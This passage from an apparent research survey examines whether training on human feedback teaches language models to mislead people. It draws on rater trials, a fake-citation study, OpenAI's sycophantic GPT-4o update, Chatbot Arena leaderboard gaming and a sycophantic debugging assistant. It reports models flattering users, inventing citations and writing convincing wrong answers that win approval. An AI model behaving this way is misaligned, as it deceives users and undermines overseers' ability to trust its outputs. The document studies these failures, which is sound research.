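The critique does not invalidate the measurements of the raters. Whatever led the policies to write as they did, people who could see the passage and had money at stake accepted the same wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often. A policy trained against a judge that couldn't see the passage had learned something that also worked on people who could. No gold-model experiment has shown that kind of transfer to people.

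It is unsettled whether ordinary training produces such policies. The critics' repaired run is good evidence that a policy with enough information will learn to give correct answers when they are rewarded, but it isn't evidence that the remaining mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose the false positive rate in that run had risen as it did in the original, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, 51 of 100 answers would be wrong and raters would accept about 24 of them. After training, 28 would be wrong and raters would accept about 20. Users would be better off overall, but any given mistake would be much more likely to get past them.

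The programming result is the better evidence about ordinary training because the critics found less wrong with it. But it is based on ten students, and its reward was a rule researchers wrote to imitate raters' habits, not a model that learned those habits from ratings. All of the policies were also small by current standards. A stronger policy would be better at both giving right answers and writing convincing wrong ones, and these experiments can't show which effect would dominate.

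### The same study with a gold model

Much of this depends on having both the raters and the answer key. Suppose the researchers had collected the raters' verdicts only on outputs from the starting policy and trained a gold model on them. The gold model would then judge everything the trained policies wrote.

| Finding | Gold model with answer key | Gold model without answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rises | Remains, as a rise in the gold score | Remains, as a rise in the gold score |
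| Correctness barely changes | Remains | Disappears |
| Raters accept more wrong outputs | Becomes a finding about the gold model | Disappears |
| Most raters get worse, despite equal effort | Disappears | Disappears |
| Raters explain what convinced them | Disappears | Disappears |

The last column shows the standard gold-model design, which becomes more misleading as the gold model copies the raters more accurately. If the gold model copied them perfectly, its score would rise by 6 to 14 points, and the researchers would report that training had worked without overoptimization.

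A gold model that copies human raters imperfectly could overestimate or underestimate their approval. It might learn from the early verdicts that self-contradictory arguments are usually wrong. Once the policy stopped contradicting itself, the policy's score would rise, perhaps further than human approval did. Alternatively, a large gold model that can search a whole passage in seconds might catch the invented quotations. The policy's score would then fall, and the researchers would conclude that the outputs had become visibly bad when real raters were approving more of them.

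The dispute over the reading task is a real example of the ambiguity. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original run, the reward model's score rose while accuracy slipped. In their fully repaired run, the score also rose, but accuracy climbed by more than 20 points. The two scores aren't in comparable units, so it took the answer key to tell which run had produced the better policy.

### Later trials

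In 2025, Liang and colleagues ran a trial in which human ratings could be checked against known answers. They compared the two versions of the shopping chatbot described earlier, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Each of the 200 participants, recruited online, had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

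| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, although one led them to decisions worth less, on average, than buying nothing. This closely matches the invented example in which two training runs received the same approval but produced very different numbers of right answers. The second rating, given once people knew the facts, also helps separate blind spots from taste, since the first chatbot's average fell by more than a point.

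The trial still does not show raters' blind spots being exploited during training. It compares two trained chatbots with no measurement from before training, and simulated shoppers supplied all the training feedback. The participants also had no way to check the chatbot's claims, so their mistakes came more from missing information than from inattention.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) is a larger study that used no raters and instead checked whether each cited work exists. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance, then put 900 questions to twelve openly available language models from successive stages of training. When the prompt asked for citations, the estimated share of answers containing an invented citation rose from 34% to 74% among models trained further after pretraining. Among models that had only been pretrained, it fell from 9%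 to under 1%, mostly because they stopped citing anything. A later analysis with three more models confirmed the rise but not the fall.

An invented citation is a plausible blind spot because it looks real to anyone who doesn't look it up. But the study can't confirm this, because its only human judgments are one person's labels, used to check the automated fact-checker. About a fifth of the citations that the fact-checker flagged as invented were real. In place of raters, Naboulsi used a simple preference model that was given only surface features, such as the number and format of citations. It scored answers from the further-trained models higher in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. It therefore rewarded quantity, and nobody knows whether a hurried person would do the same.

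The timing of the increase also makes it uncertain whether raters caused it. Most of the increase appeared after the models were trained to imitate example answers, before any preference training. The odds of an invented citation were then about 10 times those of the pretrained models, and they rose to about 17 times after preference training. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because a model that simply complied with requests for sources would produce much the same results.

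## Evidence from chatbots in use

In 2025, OpenAI traced a fault in its chatbot partly to its users' approval, and described which of its checks had missed the fault.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

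OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down. Its earlier, simpler explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI calls the later analysis an early assessment, and neither account includes a comparison of versions with and without each change, so how much the thumbs data contributed is unknown.

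A moderate shift in weights could have had this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, while the thumbs data score it 1.5 points above. If the thumbs data make up 20% of the reward, the flattering answer is 0.5 points behind. If they make up 50%, it is 0.25 points ahead. With λ = 0.2, the formula for the ideal policy makes flattering answers about 12 times less likely relative to candid ones at the 20% weight, and about 3.5 times more likely at 50%.

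OpenAI ran several checks before the release, and they measured different things.

| Check | Result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics and coding | Generally good | R*, where questions have right answers |
| Offline tests of chat and personality | Generally good | A stand-in for usefulness to users |
| A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | H |
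| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off | Something nearer R*, mixed with taste |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process | |

The staff testers knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy, so they had a standard apart from what users enjoy. But they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Faced with their vague unease and favourable numbers from users, OpenAI chose to follow the numbers. It later called this the wrong decision and said the testers had sensed "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics". It also promised to block future releases based on such judgments, even when A/B tests look good.

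OpenAI recognized the fault within two days of the full release, from early usage and internal signals that included user feedback. Users were also reporting the flattery, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, and OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up. So users both approved the update and helped to expose it. Perhaps these were different people, since the A/B test was small and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Or perhaps one flattering reply is pleasant, and users realize that the chatbot praises everything only after they have seen many. The second explanation fits OpenAI's first account, in which the company said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

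Neither account reports whether the users in the A/B test later changed their minds, so we can't tell how much of their approval came from a blind spot and how much from taste.

### Users and paid annotators

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025), a critical re-examination of the rater trial, accepts that optimizing for human feedback has misled people in real products. But it attributes those cases to feedback from users, which it describes as "importantly different" from the annotators' feedback in a standard RLHF pipeline.

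Annotators usually judge answers to somebody else's question, and developers can train them, give them guidelines and dismiss those who do badly. Users judge answers to their own questions, without instructions, and click a feedback button only if they feel like it. A user's message may also reveal what they believe, so a policy can learn to fit its answer to the person who will rate it, whereas an answer meant for annotators has to please whichever annotator happens to get it.

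This can reverse the effect of training even if users and annotators come from the same population. Suppose 30% of people hold a misconception. They prefer an answer that agrees with it 90% of the time, and everyone else does so 10% of the time. A random annotator then prefers the agreeing answer 34% of the time. But users who state the misconception in a question hold it, so they prefer the agreeing answer 90% of the time. If 20% of the starting policy's answers agree with the misconception, then by the earlier formula for sycophancy with λ = 1, training on annotators' choices lowers that share to 11%, while training on users' choices raises it to 69%. The conjecture by Shapira and colleagues about people who rate answers to their own prompts rests on the same reasoning.

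Users also have advantages over annotators because they know their own circumstances and can find out whether the code ran or the restaurant existed. An annotator with a few minutes may approve an error that the user would discover later that day. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong. So annotators might have rejected the flattery that ChatGPT's users approved, and users might catch some of the wrong programs that raters accepted in the trial by Wen and colleagues.

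### Competing for votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own questions, as users do, but they compare two answers side by side without knowing which models wrote them, as annotators do. The site, now called Arena, converts their votes into scores with essentially the same formula that developers use to fit reward models. A model's score therefore measures H, and developers have a reason to optimize that score because a high rank brings publicity.

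*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. This practice is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, with the site's voters as judges.

The winning version's score may be partly due to luck. Arena's *Our response* estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that the effect disappears as new votes come in. On the usual Elo scale, an 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of comparisons instead of 50%. Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, but Arena points out that these depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary.

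The operators also argue that any larger gain must come from a substantially better model. That follows only if "better" means "preferred by voters", because new votes correct for luck but not for a flaw that voters like or overlook.

Singh and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of Arena data and other data. They tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

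| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the general knowledge score fell slightly. Arena objects that a language model, GPT-4o, judged the ArenaHard answers instead of people. The objection is fair, so the middle column measures G instead of H. The last column is based on an answer key, but a model can become much better at writing emails or explaining code without knowing more facts. The researchers acknowledge that most of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

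### The Llama 4 dispute

Meta announced in April 2025 that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on the leaderboard, putting it in second place. The version Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). Scores on the site are often so close, however, that ranks exaggerate the differences. The leaderboard's operators published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. They said Meta should have disclosed that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

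According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the site's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, and Meta said it experiments with many of them. Meta also denied training on test questions. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

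The two versions' ranks show that voters preferred the experimental one, but not whether it was also less accurate. Placing the case on an overoptimization curve would also require knowing how Meta tuned the model and how far it moved from its starting point.

Surge AI's staff reviewed 500 votes from the site and disagreed with 52%. In one case, voters preferred an answer that placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene over one that placed it correctly. That example looks like a blind spot, since few people remember the film so exactly. The 52% is harder to believe as a general figure. Leaving ties aside, random votes would disagree with any reviewer about half the time, so the figure would mean that votes carry no information about quality as Surge AI judges it. Surge AI also sells human ratings, which gives it an interest in showing that free ones are poor.

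### What style-adjusted rankings imply

Arena's operators have tried to separate style from content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula for the scores. Using only length, the logarithm of the odds that model A beats model B becomes

β_A − β_B + γz, where z = (length of A's answer − length of B's) / (sum of the two lengths).

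β is a model's strength and γ is the effect of length. Dividing by the sum makes z about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The full version also counts headers, bold text and lists.

Length had the largest effect by far. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The experimental Llama 4 model later fell from second place to fifth under the same kind of adjustment.

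Arena's *Sentiment Control* added controls for emojis and tone, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

Voters therefore tend to choose answers with certain styles, but this is not evidence that style makes them miss errors. Both analyses are observational, and a longer answer may win because it explains more. In the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people usually preferred the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. Part of the apparent preference for length on Chatbot Arena may therefore be a preference for content, and adjusting for length could penalize models for being thorough. However, the experiment's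 participants were not the Chatbot Arena voters, and its rewritten answers may have contained more padding than ordinary long ones.

### Novices with an agreeable assistant

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether people notice that a chatbot is agreeing with their mistakes. Twenty-four undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning each tried to fix two programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot and one with a less sycophantic one. Each program contained four planted errors. Participants wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix the program with the chatbot's help.

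Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received the same list of the user's misconceptions, which another language model had inferred. The only difference was that the researchers instructed one to be sycophantic. The two scored about the same on computer science questions from MMLU, so the instruction had not made the chatbot generally less capable.

The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each participant achieved:

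(F1 after repair − F1 at the start) / (F1 of the fully repaired program − F1 at the start).

F1 measures accuracy, counting both missed cases and false alarms. Participants achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot but 5% with the sycophantic one, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely, and some participants made their programs worse.

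Participants asked mistaken questions at about the same rate with both chatbots and relied on them to a similar degree, but the chatbots' replies differed. One participant received irrelevant code that confirmed a mistaken idea, spent several turns trying to make it run, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

Ratings of the two chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly, though a sample of 24 is too small to rule out a modest difference. In interviews, 12 of the 24 participants said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots, five described one unrelated to sycophancy, such as tone or formatting, and seven described something like sycophancy. Some blamed their own questions for the sycophantic chatbot's poor advice. But participants weren't wholly unaware, since they rated that chatbot lower for suggesting alternatives and felt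 that their programs had improved less with it.

As in the shopping trial, H was similar for both chatbots while R* differed greatly. Equal ratings would neither reward nor penalize a policy for agreeing with users, so even a slight preference for agreement, like the one Sharma and colleagues found in preference data, could lead training to favor it. The study involved no training. The researchers encouraged participants to state their beliefs because the two chatbots behaved alike when asked open questions, so the effect is probably smaller in everyday use.

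Bo and colleagues could measure the harm because they had planted the errors and knew what a repaired program should achieve. Outside a study, a company usually learns of such a fault only when somebody notices it, as happened with GPT-4o. Public incidents therefore overrepresent conspicuous faults, and their number is no basis for estimating how many errors users approve without ever finding out.
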